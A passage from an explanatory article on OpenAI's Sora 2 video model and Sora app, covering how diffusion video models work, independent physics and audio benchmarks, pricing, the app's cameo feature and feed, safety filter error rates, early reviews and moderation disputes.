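# OpenAI's Sora 2 video model and Sora app: the launch of September 2025 and what followed

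## AI video before September 2025

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generated short videos with matching sound, and Sora, an invite-only iPhone app for making these videos and sharing them in a vertical feed. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026 and ended outside developers' access to the model on 24 September 2026, according to its page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

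Sora 2 was OpenAI's second text-to-video model, a type of AI model that produces a video clip from a written description. The company previewed the first Sora in February 2024 and opened it to paying ChatGPT subscribers that December. By the time Sora 2 launched, OpenAI had rivals in the United States and China, some of which gave their models away. Most of these systems worked in much the same way.

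### How a diffusion transformer makes a video

The first Sora was a diffusion transformer, a model that turns random noise into a video step by step, using a transformer to decide what noise to remove. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT, processes a long sequence of small units and lets each unit draw on information from the others. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) introduced the combination for still images. Earlier diffusion models mostly used a U-Net, which passes a picture through local filters. Peebles and Xie trained 12 versions of their model and found that the more computation a version used on each image, the better its images scored, which gave anyone with enough computer chips a fairly dependable way to improve results.

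OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), a technical report released with the preview, outlines how the company carried the idea over to video. OpenAI deliberately left out the details of the model, including its size and compression ratios. Other companies have published such figures for their models, chiefly Alibaba in *Wan* (2025) and Tencent in *HunyuanVideo* (2024). Both models follow the same outline as Sora, though Sora's figures may have differed.

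Raw video holds far too much data for a transformer, so a separate network first compresses the clip in height, width and time. The result is a smaller grid, the "latent space", in which each position holds a short list of numbers summarising a small block of the original. Alibaba and Tencent both compressed 8-fold in height and width and 4-fold in time, and Tencent's comparison table lists three other open models with the same ratio. Nearly all large image and video generators still work in a compressed space, according to *Generative Models* (2026), an overview of the field.

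Next the model cuts the grid into patches, small blocks of compressed video that each cover some space and some time. It handles each patch as one unit, much as a language model handles a fragment of a word. OpenAI liked patches because a clip of any length or shape can be turned into a sequence of them, and a still image can be treated as a video with one frame. Sora could therefore train on widescreen and vertical footage without cropping. A comparison model that OpenAI trained on square crops sometimes generated videos with the subject partly out of frame.

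Here is an illustrative example, using the Alibaba and Tencent ratios on a 10-second clip at 1280×720 pixels and 30 frames a second:

| Stage | Time × height × width | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Original clip | 300 × 720 × 1280 | about 276 million pixels |
| After compression | 75 × 90 × 160 | 1.08 million positions |
| After cutting into 2×2 patches | 75 × 45 × 80 | 270,000 patches |

These two models shrink the data about 48-fold. There are 256 times fewer positions than pixels, but each position holds 16 numbers, while a pixel holds three (red, green and blue).

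Then comes the noise. During training, the engineers take a compressed real clip, blend it with random noise and have the model work out what lies underneath. *Wan* gives the formula. If x₁ is the real clip, x₀ is pure noise and t runs from 0 to 1, the model receives

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

along with t and a caption, and has to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction that leads from the noise to the clip. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. OpenAI described Sora's task as predicting the clean patches themselves. The two tasks are closer than they sound: adding (1 − t) times the direction to xₜ gives back x₁, so a model that knows one can calculate the other.

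To make a new video, the software starts with a grid of the right size filled with random noise, rather than a real clip. The model computes a direction in which to change the grid, the software moves the grid a little way in that direction, and the process repeats. Alibaba's model typically takes about 50 such steps.

The text steers every one of them. A language network converts the prompt into numbers, and each layer of the transformer in *Wan* lets the patches consult those numbers. Many diffusion models add a trick called classifier-free guidance, which Peebles and Xie set out for images. The model makes its prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the software exaggerates the difference:

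guided prediction = prediction without text + s × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

Setting s above 1 makes the output follow the prompt more closely. Alibaba also used this method. OpenAI's report does not state whether Sora did.

Once the steps are finished, a decoder, trained to reverse the compression, converts the clean grid back into pixels.

Longer clips require much more computation. In Alibaba's design, every patch is compared with every other patch in the clip. For the 270,000 patches above, that means some 73 billion pairs in each layer at each step, and doubling the clip's length quadruples the number. Alibaba's engineers found that at a million patches, these comparisons can take up 95% of training time. Meta reduced the count in *Movie Gen* (2024), its video research project, by compressing 8-fold in time as well and limiting video to 16 frames a second, which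 fitted 16 seconds into about 73,000 patches. Comparing patches across the whole clip makes the video more consistent. In *Creating video from text*, the web page for the preview, OpenAI credited Sora's access to many frames at once for keeping a subject the same after it had briefly left the picture.

### Captions written by a machine

A text-to-video model learns to connect words with images from captioned videos, but the captions on web videos tend to be short and vague. To get better captions, OpenAI used a technique from DALL·E 3, its image generator. It trained a separate model to describe videos in detail, then used that model to caption the whole training set. OpenAI reported that this improved the overall quality of the videos and how well they matched the text, but it didn't publish measurements of either.

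The captioning model in Tencent's *HunyuanVideo* writes a structured caption for each clip, with separate fields for the background, style, shot type, lighting and atmosphere, among others. A second model labels the camera movement as one of 14 types. Because these captions name shot types and camera movements, a generator trained on them can respond to a request for a close-up or a slow pan.

The method creates a problem because people usually type prompts of only a line or so. OpenAI therefore had its language model, GPT, expand each prompt into a long description before Sora received it, and Alibaba did the same with a language model of its own. One example in *Wan* starts with a single sentence about a camera following a motorboat that chases dolphins. The rewritten version adds a driver with a life jacket, a helmet and an excited expression, and a bright blue sky with a few clouds. Much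 of the invented detail that seemed to come from the video model probably came from the language model.

OpenAI was vaguer about the footage itself. Its *Sora System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks, safeguards and safety tests, lists only broad categories: public datasets and web crawls, data from partner companies, and material OpenAI had commissioned or made.

### The first Sora

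OpenAI previewed Sora on 15 February 2024 by publishing clips of up to a minute. It gave access only to a group of artists, designers and filmmakers, and to "red teamers", experts who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.

When it previewed Sora, OpenAI described video generators as early versions of a world simulator, its name for a model that predicts how physical scenes unfold. Bill Peebles, co-inventor of the diffusion transformer and lead research scientist for Sora, said at the public launch that the project aimed to "build AI systems that really deeply understand the world and its physics", as AIwire (2024) reported. OpenAI's argument was that a model has to learn something about how objects behave to predict the missing parts of a video well. Nobody had programmed Sora with rules about three-dimensional space or solid objects, yet scenery kept its shape as the camera moved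 around it, and people hidden from view often reappeared. Sora could also imitate the game *Minecraft*, controlling the player while generating the world around him. OpenAI called these abilities "purely phenomena of scale" and expected more computation to produce more of them.

The evidence for this was a set of clips that OpenAI had picked, though OpenAI also acknowledged that Sora had trouble with the physics of complex scenes, with cause and effect, and with telling left from right. Glass did not shatter properly. The technical report cites a man leaving bite marks in a burger as a success, while the preview page warns that someone might bite a cookie and leave no mark, so Sora apparently got this right only some of the time. OpenAI also posted some clips labelled as failures, including one of a plastic chair that does not behave like a rigid object and one of wolf pups that appear from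 nowhere. Outside observers found flaws in the showpieces too. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI’s New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* pointed to a necklace that came and went and a leather jacket that grew longer in the best-known clip, of a woman walking through Tokyo.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether scale would fix such errors by training video models on simple moving objects, work covered in The Decoder's *AI video generators like OpenAI's Sora don't grasp basic physics, study finds*. Their models were nearly perfect on situations like those in training but failed on unfamiliar ones, even for motion in a straight line. One model trained on fast balls made a slow ball reverse direction after a few frames. Larger models and more data helped only modestly. Sora trained on far more varied footage, so fewer scenes would have been unfamiliar to it, and the study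 does not settle what Sora had learned. But it is a serious objection to the word "simulator", because people mostly want simulators for situations that nobody has filmed. OpenAI still kept to the idea when it announced the app's closure, with a spokesperson telling Axios (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026) that the Sora researchers would continue working on world simulation, now for robotics.

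OpenAI released Sora to the public on 9 December 2024, almost ten months after the preview. This version, called Sora Turbo, was faster and had its own website. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) sets out the terms. Clips could run to 20 seconds, a third of the length OpenAI had promised in the preview, at a resolution of up to 1080p. The cheaper ChatGPT subscription, Plus, covered 50 low-resolution videos a month. Users had to be adults, and OpenAI did not offer the product in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. The site already had feeds of other people's creations, and a few testers could make videos from images of real people.

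OpenAI warned that this version, too, often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over longer stretches. The reception was cooler than in February. Digital Trends' *Is this really the best Sora can do?* reported that its reviewer and many other early users were unimpressed. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) later compared the February 2024 model to GPT-1, the first and weakest of the company's language models.

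### The competition by September 2025

Part of the trouble was that competitors were releasing their own models. According to the chronology in *Wan*, Luma, Kuaishou's Kling and Runway's Gen-3 came out in June 2024, MiniMax's Hailuo in September, and Google's Veo 2 in December, the same month as Sora. Tencent also published its model for anyone to download that December, and Alibaba did the same within a few months.

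On 20 May 2025, Google introduced Veo 3, its first video model to generate audio, including background noise and even dialogue between characters, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Veo 3 and Imagen 4 Generative AI Models Crank the Realism* (2025). At first, only American subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that AI video was "emerging from the silent era" for the first time, according to Outlook Business' *Google Unveils Veo 3 at I/O 2025* (2025). Veo's competitors Sora and Pika still made silent clips, and TechRadar's *Google's Veo 3 marks the end of AI video's 'silent era'* (2025) said the difference might be a game changer.

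"For the first time" slightly overstated Google's achievement, because Meta had shown synchronised audio in *Movie Gen* in October 2024, using a second model to generate sound effects and music for the finished video. But Movie Gen was a research project, while Veo 3 added speech and had paying users. PetaPixel's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Video Model Generates Audio and Has Its Own App* (2025) correctly presented sound as a change from the first Sora, but OpenAI was late, since Google's customers had been making talking videos for four months.

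Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos, days before the Sora app came out. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) called the Sora app OpenAI's biggest attempt so far at a social product and noted that it followed similar moves by Meta. AP News' *OpenAI's Sora joins Meta in pushing AI-generated videos* (2025) described the app as an attempt to attract people who watched short videos on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook. Meta already owned Instagram and Facebook, while OpenAI had no social network.

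## The Sora 2 model: sound, physics and test results

The most obvious change in Sora 2 was that it generated speech, sound effects and background noise along with the picture. OpenAI claimed that the model could follow intricate instructions across several shots while keeping the scene consistent, and that its videos obeyed the laws of physics better than those of earlier models. The announcement included sample clips, such as one of a figure skater performing a triple axel with a cat on her head, but no test scores.

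One sample prompt shows how detailed the instructions could be. For five seconds of a dragon flying past spires of ice, it specifies the lens, the filters, the colours of the highlights and shadows, the camera's path and the sound of the wings on each downstroke. It also includes a request for 4K, a resolution that OpenAI never offered in its API, the paid interface through which outside developers used the model.

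### The missed basketball shot

OpenAI's main example of better physics was a basketball player missing a shot. In earlier models the ball might "spontaneously teleport to the hoop", because those models would distort reality to carry out the prompt. OpenAI wrote that in Sora 2 the ball would rebound off the backboard.

In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, distinguished "model failure", where the video breaks the laws of physics, from "agent failure", where a simulated player simply misses. He said Sora 2 deferred to physics "most of the time".

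The distinction matters for OpenAI's plan to build world simulators, because people use a simulator to find out what would happen if they tried something. A model in which every throw lands can't help an engineer compare two ways for a robot to throw a ball. Showing misses is in some tension with the claim about following instructions, though, because a user who asks for a basket and gets a rebound has a more realistic clip but not the one they wanted.

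OpenAI also thought Sora 2 might be "the GPT‑3.5 moment for video", referring to the language model behind ChatGPT at its launch in 2022. Peebles told Sequoia Capital that he meant a model usable enough for mass adoption. He said that running scientific experiments inside a video model would take another jump in quality, a "GPT-4 breakthrough". The comparison was therefore partly a prediction about popularity, which physics tests could not confirm.

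### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) lists three broad sources of training data: public material from the internet, data accessed through partners, and material that users or OpenAI's trainers and researchers provided or generated. It does not describe the model's architecture or give its size or the amount of computing used.

In the Sequoia interview, Peebles explained Sora in terms of the same diffusion transformers and patches as the first version. He said that generating the whole clip at once fixed the tendency of older systems to lose quality as a video went on. When the interviewer asked whether Sora 2 was simply a bigger model, Peebles replied that his team had also spent a long time on core research, but he didn't say what had come out of it. He credited scale for most of the improvement in how simulated people behave.

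Peebles also said that the team had thought hard about the mix of training data, and that some choices favored fun over realism. People love generating anime, for instance, but a model probably learns little about aerodynamics from a flying dragon.

OpenAI disclosed even less about the sound. Its developer guide, *Video generation with Sora*, mentions only "years of research into multimodal diffusion". Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *AVBench* that Sora 2 and Veo 3 generate picture and sound together, using patches that combine the two. That would differ from Meta's *Movie Gen*, which added a soundtrack to a finished video. Their account is plausible, but neither the system card nor the developer guide addresses it.

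### Versions, clip lengths and prices

Sora 2 came in two versions. The standard model was faster, and OpenAI recommended it for drafts and social media. Sora 2 Pro was slower and cost more, but produced more polished and stable results. At launch, ChatGPT Pro subscribers could use Sora 2 Pro on the Sora website.

Clips in the app could initially last up to 10 seconds, according to eWeek's *Sora 2 Update*. On 16 October 2025 OpenAI raised the limit to 15 seconds for everyone and to 25 seconds for Pro subscribers on the web, according to an OpenAI post quoted in ForkLog's *OpenAI and Google Unveil Updates to Video Models Sora and Veo*. Pro subscribers also got storyboards, a tool for planning a video.

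Developers had different limits. OpenAI opened the API to them on 6 October 2025, according to its *Changelog*. At first they could choose clips of 4, 8 or 12 seconds, even with Pro, according to settings a user copied into *Sora-2-pro longer videos not working?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. On 12 March 2026 OpenAI raised the maximum to 20 seconds and added 1080p output for Pro. It also let developers extend a finished clip in stages, up to two minutes in total.

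OpenAI charged by the second, at the rates in OpenAI's *Sora 2* and OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro*, its pages for the two models:

| Version | Resolution (landscape or portrait) | Price per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 1280×720 | $0.10 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1280×720 | $0.30 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1792×1024 | $0.50 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1920×1080, from 12 March 2026 | $0.70 |

A 12-second clip thus cost $1.20 with the standard model and at least $3.60 with Pro. Twenty seconds in 1080p cost $14.

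On 13 January 2026 OpenAI moved developers who requested the standard model to a newer build, dated 8 December 2025. It didn't describe the differences in the changelog entry, so tests run before and after 13 January may have used slightly different models.

### Independent tests of the physics

Several research groups have compared Sora 2's physics with that of Google's Veo and of open models, which anyone can download. *MMGR* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) and *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) ranked Sora 2 first. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (Pothiraj, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found it about level with Veo 3. All three papers relied on AI models to judge the videos.

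| Test | Prompts | Sora 2 | Veo | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, simple interactions | 25 | 76% | 42% (Veo 3) | 27% (Wan 2.2) |
| Cai and colleagues, sports | 25 | 64% | 60% (Veo 3) | 21% (Wan 2.2) |
| Wang and colleagues | 50 | 86% | 72% (Veo 3.1) | 66% (two Wan models) |
| Pothiraj and colleagues, physics questions | 65 | 69% | 68% (Veo 3) | 46% (Wan 2.1 and Cosmos 2.5) |

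The simple interactions in Cai and colleagues' test involved solids and liquids, and the sports included ballet, skiing and diving. A video succeeded only if it passed on physics, motion, realism and match to the prompt. Sora 2's average success rate across the two sets was 70%, compared with 51% for Veo 3 and 24% for Wan 2.2. But nearly all of Sora 2's lead over Veo 3 came from the simple interactions. On sports, the kind of scene OpenAI had advertised, the lead was four percentage points.

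Sora 2 did much worse on the rest of that benchmark. It solved none of the mazes or Sudoku puzzles. It also scored zero on two of the four navigation tasks, including one that required moving to a nearby goal inside a building, on which Veo 3 scored 60%. No video model solved a Sudoku, and an answer that broke even one requirement scored zero. Still, the navigation result weakens the case for Sora 2 as a world simulator, because moving through a building is an ordinary physical situation.

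Wang and colleagues took 50 prompts with clear physical interactions from a collection of captioned real videos. Their AI judge passed 43 of Sora 2's clips and 36 of Veo 3.1's. With so few clips, a gap at least that wide would turn up about one time in twelve even if the two models were equally good.

The judge model made mistakes, although the researchers had trained it specially on pairs of videos, one real and one showing something impossible. In a separate trial on 500 videos, it caught only 75.6% of the physically implausible ones. One off-the-shelf model caught just 10.4%, because it rated nearly every video as plausible. Dull videos can also score well on this kind of test. The smallest Wan model tied for the best result among open models, and Wang and colleagues put this down to its simpler movements, which leave less to go wrong.

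Pothiraj and colleagues tried to separate physics errors from other errors. For each prompt, an AI model wrote a set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are two pillows, whether the grabber tool releases the tennis ball, and whether the pillows compress when something lands on them. If the answer to one question was no, every question that depended on it also counted as a no.

Sora 2 scored 95% on objects, 75% on actions and 69% on physics, compared with 98%, 78% and 68% for Veo 3. All four models in the study did better on objects than on actions or physics. The drop is partly due to the method, because a model automatically fails the physics questions attached to any action missing from its video. The differences between Sora 2 and Veo 3 are too small to rank them, since Sora 2's physics score had a margin of seven points either way when the researchers regenerated the questions.

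The AI judges were much less reliable on actions and physics than on objects. The better of the two agreed with people on 88.4% of the object questions, but on only 63.4% of the action questions and 64.6% of the physics questions, where random guessing would get 50%. The judges were also biased towards answering yes. In one clip, smoke shot out sideways from burning paper, but the AI judge described it as rising.

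A judge that misses errors in every model's videos will produce inflated percentages, though the ranking of the models may still be right. The ranking could also be wrong if the models with better-looking videos make subtler errors, which are easier to miss.

Human experts were much harsher in *Physion-Eval* (2026), finding at least one physical glitch in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person videos from five leading models. These figures pool the models, and every scene depended on a clear physical process, so they are not a score for Sora 2. But they give reason to doubt a figure like 86% plausible.

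Another way around the problem is to measure the motion directly. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses software to estimate quantities such as the size, position and speed of objects in a video, then checks them against physical laws. It uses an AI judge mainly for properties that are hard to compute. The benchmark, dated 19 October 2026, does not include Sora 2, which OpenAI had withdrawn from developers the month before.

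Newer models in the study still had trouble with physics. The best text-to-video model tested, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 92.2 out of 100 for following the prompt and 30.0 for mechanics and conservation laws. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so 30.0 does not mean that 30% of the videos were correct, but the gap between the two scores is still very large.

### Independent tests of the sound

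Sora 2's sound was realistic but often out of sync with the picture. *VABench* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 778 text prompts covering sounds such as speech, animals, music and street noise. An AI judge gave Sora 2 the highest score for realistic audio, 4.38 out of 5, just ahead of Veo 3's 4.31.

The researchers also used a specialised program to estimate how far the sound was out of step with the picture. Sora 2 came last of nine systems, scoring 0.72 against 0.52 for Veo 3 (lower is better). Although Sora 2 produces sound and picture in one model, it scored worse than all six systems that used a silent video model and a separate program to add the sound afterwards. Its lip movements also matched the speech less well than those of Veo 3 or Alibaba's Wan 2.5.

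The AI judge in the same study missed most of this difference, giving both Sora 2 and Veo 3 about 4.55 for how well sound and picture fitted together. That rating also covered whether the sounds suited the scene, which may have hidden some of the difference. Yang and colleagues argue that general-purpose AI judges miss small mismatches, and they trained their own judge on clips whose sound they had shifted by as little as 0.2 seconds.

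*BRITE* (2026) found the same split using about 100 prompts for implausible scenes. Sora 2 scored higher than Veo 3.1 on the sound itself (0.76 to 0.69) but lower on synchronisation (0.55 to 0.63). *Omni-Judge* (2026), which ran 300 prompts through Sora 2 and Veo 3, includes examples in which Sora 2's colours flicker or its picture freezes while Veo 3's stays steady. These examples don't establish how often this happened.

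### Ranking against later models

Competitors soon overtook Sora 2 Pro in general appeal. After OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026, *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reported that Sora 2 Pro ranked 19th on the text-to-video leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. It was well behind models from ByteDance, Kling, xAI and Google.

That leaderboard is based on people's votes between pairs of clips, so it measures preference rather than physics. The standard Sora 2 did better on a narrower test two months later. In *BRITE*, it scored 0.65 for depicting the requested action, against 0.61 for Runway's newer Gen-4.5 and 0.58 for Veo 3.1.

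## The app at launch and its first reviews

Ordinary users got access to Sora 2 through the Sora app, which at launch ran only on iPhones in the United States and Canada. After downloading the app, new users had to sign up and wait for a notification that they had access. OpenAI said in its launch post that it used invitations to make sure people joined with their friends. The invitations probably also helped to ration computing power, since making videos was free at first.

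### From prompt to feed

The app showed users a vertical feed of short videos. In their New York Times review, *OpenAI's new video app is jaw-dropping (for better and worse)*, Isaac and Tan (2025) called the app a clone of TikTok, down to the feed's name, "For You."

Users made a video by typing a description. When Platformer tested the app on launch day for *OpenAI launches a social network*, each clip took a few minutes, and the app sent a notification when it was ready. The reviewer's clips included a walk through San Francisco with a bulldog and a podcast recording in which the microphone became sentient. Users could then share a clip with followers, send it privately to friends or download it, and it appeared in the feed only if they chose to post it there.

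The other way to start was to remix someone else's video, altering it to make a new one. That way, people didn't have to think of an idea, which was the hardest part.

### Cameos and the fight over the name

TikTok and Instagram already carried plenty of AI video, but they lacked Sora's cameo feature, which put a consenting person's recorded face and voice into generated videos. During sign-up, the app asked users to read a series of numbers to the camera and turn their head as instructed. OpenAI used this recording both to verify the person's identity and to capture their likeness. Platformer found the face and body surprisingly good but said the voice only sometimes sounded right.

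Users chose whether only they, their friends, or everyone could put their cameo in a video. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let anyone use his, and videos of him soon spread across the app. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people could see every video containing their likeness, including other users' drafts. They could delete any of these videos and withdraw permission at any time. But these controls only worked inside Sora, so revoking permission did not remove clips that someone had already downloaded and posted elsewhere, such as on Instagram.

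Some of OpenAI's surviving pages, including the launch post, call cameos "characters" because OpenAI lost the early rulings in a trademark case. The company Cameo, which sells personalised videos from celebrities, sued in October 2025. On 21 November, Judge Eumi K. Lee temporarily barred OpenAI from using the name in Sora, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Temporarily Blocked From Using ‘Cameo’ in Sora IP Lawsuit* (2025). OpenAI then renamed the feature.

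In February 2026 Lee barred OpenAI from using the name "cameo" while the case continued. OpenAI had argued that the word merely described the feature, which would have made it harder to protect as a trademark. The court found that the word "suggests rather than describes the feature", The American Bazaar reported. OpenAI still disputed that anyone could own the word exclusively, but it dropped its appeal in April because it was shutting Sora down, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Drops Appeal of ‘Cameo’ Trademark Ban After Sora Shutdown* (2026).

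### How the feed chose videos

OpenAI knew that people would compare Sora to the apps they blamed for "doomscrolling", and it promised a different kind of feed. The fullest account of that feed is OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). The available version is dated 3 February 2026, four months after launch, so some details may have been added after the app's first weeks. But much of the text is probably older, because OpenAI had linked to a feed philosophy on launch day and the February version still uses the word "Cameo", which OpenAI had replaced by then.

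The ranking system could draw on several kinds of information:

- what the user had posted, liked, commented on, remixed and followed, plus their rough location
- their ChatGPT history, unless they turned this off
- how other people had responded to a video, including views, likes, remixes and requests to see less like it
- the creator's follower count and the success of their earlier posts
- whether the video seemed safe and appropriate

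Most of these are standard for a social network. The ChatGPT history was not, and few competitors could have matched it.

By default, the feed strongly favoured videos from people the user followed or interacted with. It also favoured videos that the system predicted would inspire the user to make their own. Steerable ranking let users change the selection by typing what they wanted to see, and OpenAI's language models turned these requests into recommendations. The app also periodically asked users about their wellbeing and offered to adjust the feed.

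The app limited how much teenagers could scroll by default and had stricter cameo rules for them. Adults could not start conversations with teenagers, and the app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults. Through ChatGPT, parents could turn off personalisation, manage direct messages or lift the scrolling limit.

OpenAI wrote at launch, "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed". Its list of signals is consistent with that claim because it doesn't include viewing time, but it gives only examples and no weights. OpenAI did not publish data that would have let outsiders check the claim. Some of the app's most enthusiastic reviewers soon found that an app that encourages people to create can still take up a lot of their time.

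### Safeguards and their test results

Before Sora 2 made a video, automated classifiers checked the prompt and any uploaded image, and blocked requests that broke OpenAI's rules. Other checks then examined the finished video's frames, a transcript of its audio and a written description of the scene. One of these checks was a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies. OpenAI also scanned the app's feed, where it applied stricter standards, and had people review reports from users.

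Videos that passed carried C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signed record of where a file came from. Downloaded clips also had a visible moving watermark. OpenAI kept its own search tools for tracing a picture or sound back to Sora.

The system card has test results for the checks on finished videos. Red teamers had collected thousands of prompts. OpenAI ran them through a version of Sora 2 that would not refuse requests, then measured how much unsafe content the checks blocked and how much harmless content they let through. For sexual content using someone's likeness, the scores were 98.40% and 97.60%. In other words, the checks missed 16 of every 1,000 unsafe outputs and wrongly blocked 24 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Here are all six categories, converted in the same way and rounded:

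| Category | Unsafe outputs missed, per 1,000 | Harmless outputs blocked, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no likeness | 40 | 38 |
| Sexual content using a likeness | 16 | 24 |
| Self-harm | 3 | 54 |
| Violence and gore | 49 | 30 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 45 | 13 |
| Extremism and hate | 32 | 9 |

These error rates don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts came from people trying to cause trouble and the real app's prompt filter would have stopped some requests before there was any output to check. The table still shows which kind of mistake OpenAI had accepted in each category. The self-harm checks missed almost nothing but blocked the most harmless videos, while the checks for extremism and hate did roughly the reverse. Even a low miss rate can let through many videos. If 100,000 violent videos reached the output checks, about 4,900 would pass at the tested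 rate.

### The first reviews

Two days after launch, M.G. Siegler, a technology writer and early investor in the video app Vine, wrote in *Sora Soars* that he found Sora nearly impossible to put down. He kept wanting to remix whatever he scrolled past: "Yes, it was incredibly dumb. Yet highly amusing!" He thought OpenAI's cleverest decision was to have everyone sign up with their own likeness. He found Meta's rival feed, Vibes, half-baked by comparison.

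A few days later Siegler, in *Sora's Slop Hits Different*, argued that Sora was "less about consumption and more about creation". "Slop" is a disparaging word for low-quality AI content online. Siegler accepted the label but found much of Sora's slop funny, and the app made him less intimidated about making things himself. He said he was unsure whether the appeal would last.

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, at first called the app "a parlor trick". He preferred Vibes and quickly tired of his Sora feed. In the Stratechery article *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption*, he announced "a complete 180" and wrote that Sora might be "the single most exciting manifestation of AI yet".

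Thompson had relied on an old rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or share, and 1% create. Now he wondered whether so few people created only because it had been so hard. His own tastes hadn't changed, but he reconsidered because of Sora's place in the App Store charts and because fans told him they were spending surprising amounts of time making videos. That was good evidence that people enjoyed creating, but it covered only about a week, when the app was new to everyone.

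Isaac and Tan had more mixed feelings. Neither knew anything about making videos, yet within minutes they had a clip of themselves arm-wrestling for the title of best tech reporter. They called Sora "a social network in disguise", of the kind that Meta and X had been trying to build. They also found it "disconcerting". When Isaac posted a clip on Instagram, half a dozen friends asked whether it was really him. He showed his partner a video of himself as a murderer from a film, and she asked him never to show her anything like it again.

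Other reviewers disliked the whole idea. The headline on Bryan Walsh's Vox article called Sora 2 "an unholy abomination". Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, wrote in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?* that the app took what made TikTok engaging and removed the last traces of human agency, leaving "an artificial high-octane slop". He was more interested in what the launch implied about OpenAI, and argued that a company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy would not be chasing advertising money with fake videos of historical figures.

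Newport got some details wrong. He wrote that users needed a paid ChatGPT account to make videos, which had been true of the first Sora, but Sora 2 was free at launch. His point about costs still holds, because giving the videos away made them a bigger expense for OpenAI. OpenAI also hadn't announced advertising in Sora. It said its only current plan was to let people pay for extra videos when demand was high. Newport's broader inference is weak too, since a company can want both a popular app and a much more powerful technology.

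The science communicator Hank Green called the new genre "SlopTok" and said that anyone who scrolled it for fun should re-examine how they used media. In his video, he demanded a single reason for Sora 2 to exist, according to The Daily Dot's *Pure fad, pure novelty*. He said that "friction matters", meaning that making a fake video of a real person ought to take some effort. Thompson's view was almost the opposite. Both thought that Sora had removed the work from making a video, but Thompson was thinking of people who had ideas but no skills, while Green was thinking of people with bad intentions.

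Tubefilter (2025) reported that other established creators, including the educational channel Kurzgesagt, had posted worries similar to Green's the same week. Rohan Sahai, who led the product at OpenAI, told Isaac and Tan that "one man’s slop is another man’s gold," that a silly joke could still mean something to a group of friends, and that the best work would rise to the top.

### What users wrote to each other

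Shen, Bhatta and colleagues analysed 254 comments on 41 Sora videos for *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (December 2025). They chose only videos with at least 10 comments, and excluded very short comments and any not in English. The study can therefore show what the more talkative users cared about, but not how common each opinion was.

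Many commenters wanted to make videos themselves. They asked for the prompt or wondered why they couldn't come up with such ideas, which supports Siegler's and Thompson's view of the app. But some treated a prompt as private property and accused others of theft, although OpenAI had built the app around remixing other people's work.

Users also looked closely at the physics. One admired the water in a clip, while another complained that ducks don't have hands. Several said they had briefly forgotten that everything on Sora was artificial. Users also suspected that some of the other commenters were bots. This suspicion fit poorly with OpenAI's promotion of the app as a way to strengthen friendships, a claim based on a week's use by its own staff.

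The most practical complaints were about moderation. Users reported that Sora blocked innocent videos without explanation and rejected prompts it had allowed the day before. The system card's results make it likely that some blocks were mistaken, and OpenAI did change its rules during October as it responded to a series of disputes.

### Violent videos and missing watermarks

On 4 October, The Guardian reported that violent and racist videos were appearing in the app. OpenAI's rules already prohibited graphic violence and hateful content, and OpenAI had warned in the system card that some violations would get past the safeguards. The company said it set strict barriers where the risks were highest and removed other material after users reported it. By 10 October, Michigan Public (2025) was reporting that users had found ways to get around some of the protections and that OpenAI was already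 making changes.

Parody made moderation harder. 404 Media's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Copyright Infringement Machine Features Nazi SpongeBobs and Criminal Pikachus* describes a clip of the cartoon character SpongeBob as Hitler, giving a speech against fish. A classifier has to distinguish hateful propaganda from a tasteless joke, and people would also disagree about which this clip is.

On 7 October, 404 Media reported that tools for removing Sora's watermark had become widespread. OpenAI still had the metadata and its internal search tools, and it said the search tools could trace videos to Sora "with high accuracy". That helped OpenAI investigate a clip, but it didn't help people who saw the clip on other apps. Even when the watermark was intact, viewers had to know what Sora was, because, as Pixel Envy's *‘Give Me a Single Reason Why Sora 2 Should Exist’* pointed out, it read "Sora" and never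 "A.I. generated".

At launch, OpenAI promised a visible watermark on all outputs. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, says only that "many outputs" have one, though every video still carries the metadata.

One interviewee in GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) noted that earlier fears about deepfakes, realistic fake videos of real people, had mostly not come true because few of the videos became popular. This is only partly reassuring, because Sora made such videos far easier to produce.

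### Copyrighted characters

At launch, Sora could use copyrighted characters unless their owners objected, a rule that angered much of the entertainment industry. Owners had to object case by case, using a copyright disputes form. The early feed was full of Pikachu, SpongeBob and characters from *South Park*, though the app blocked some others, such as Batman and Superman.

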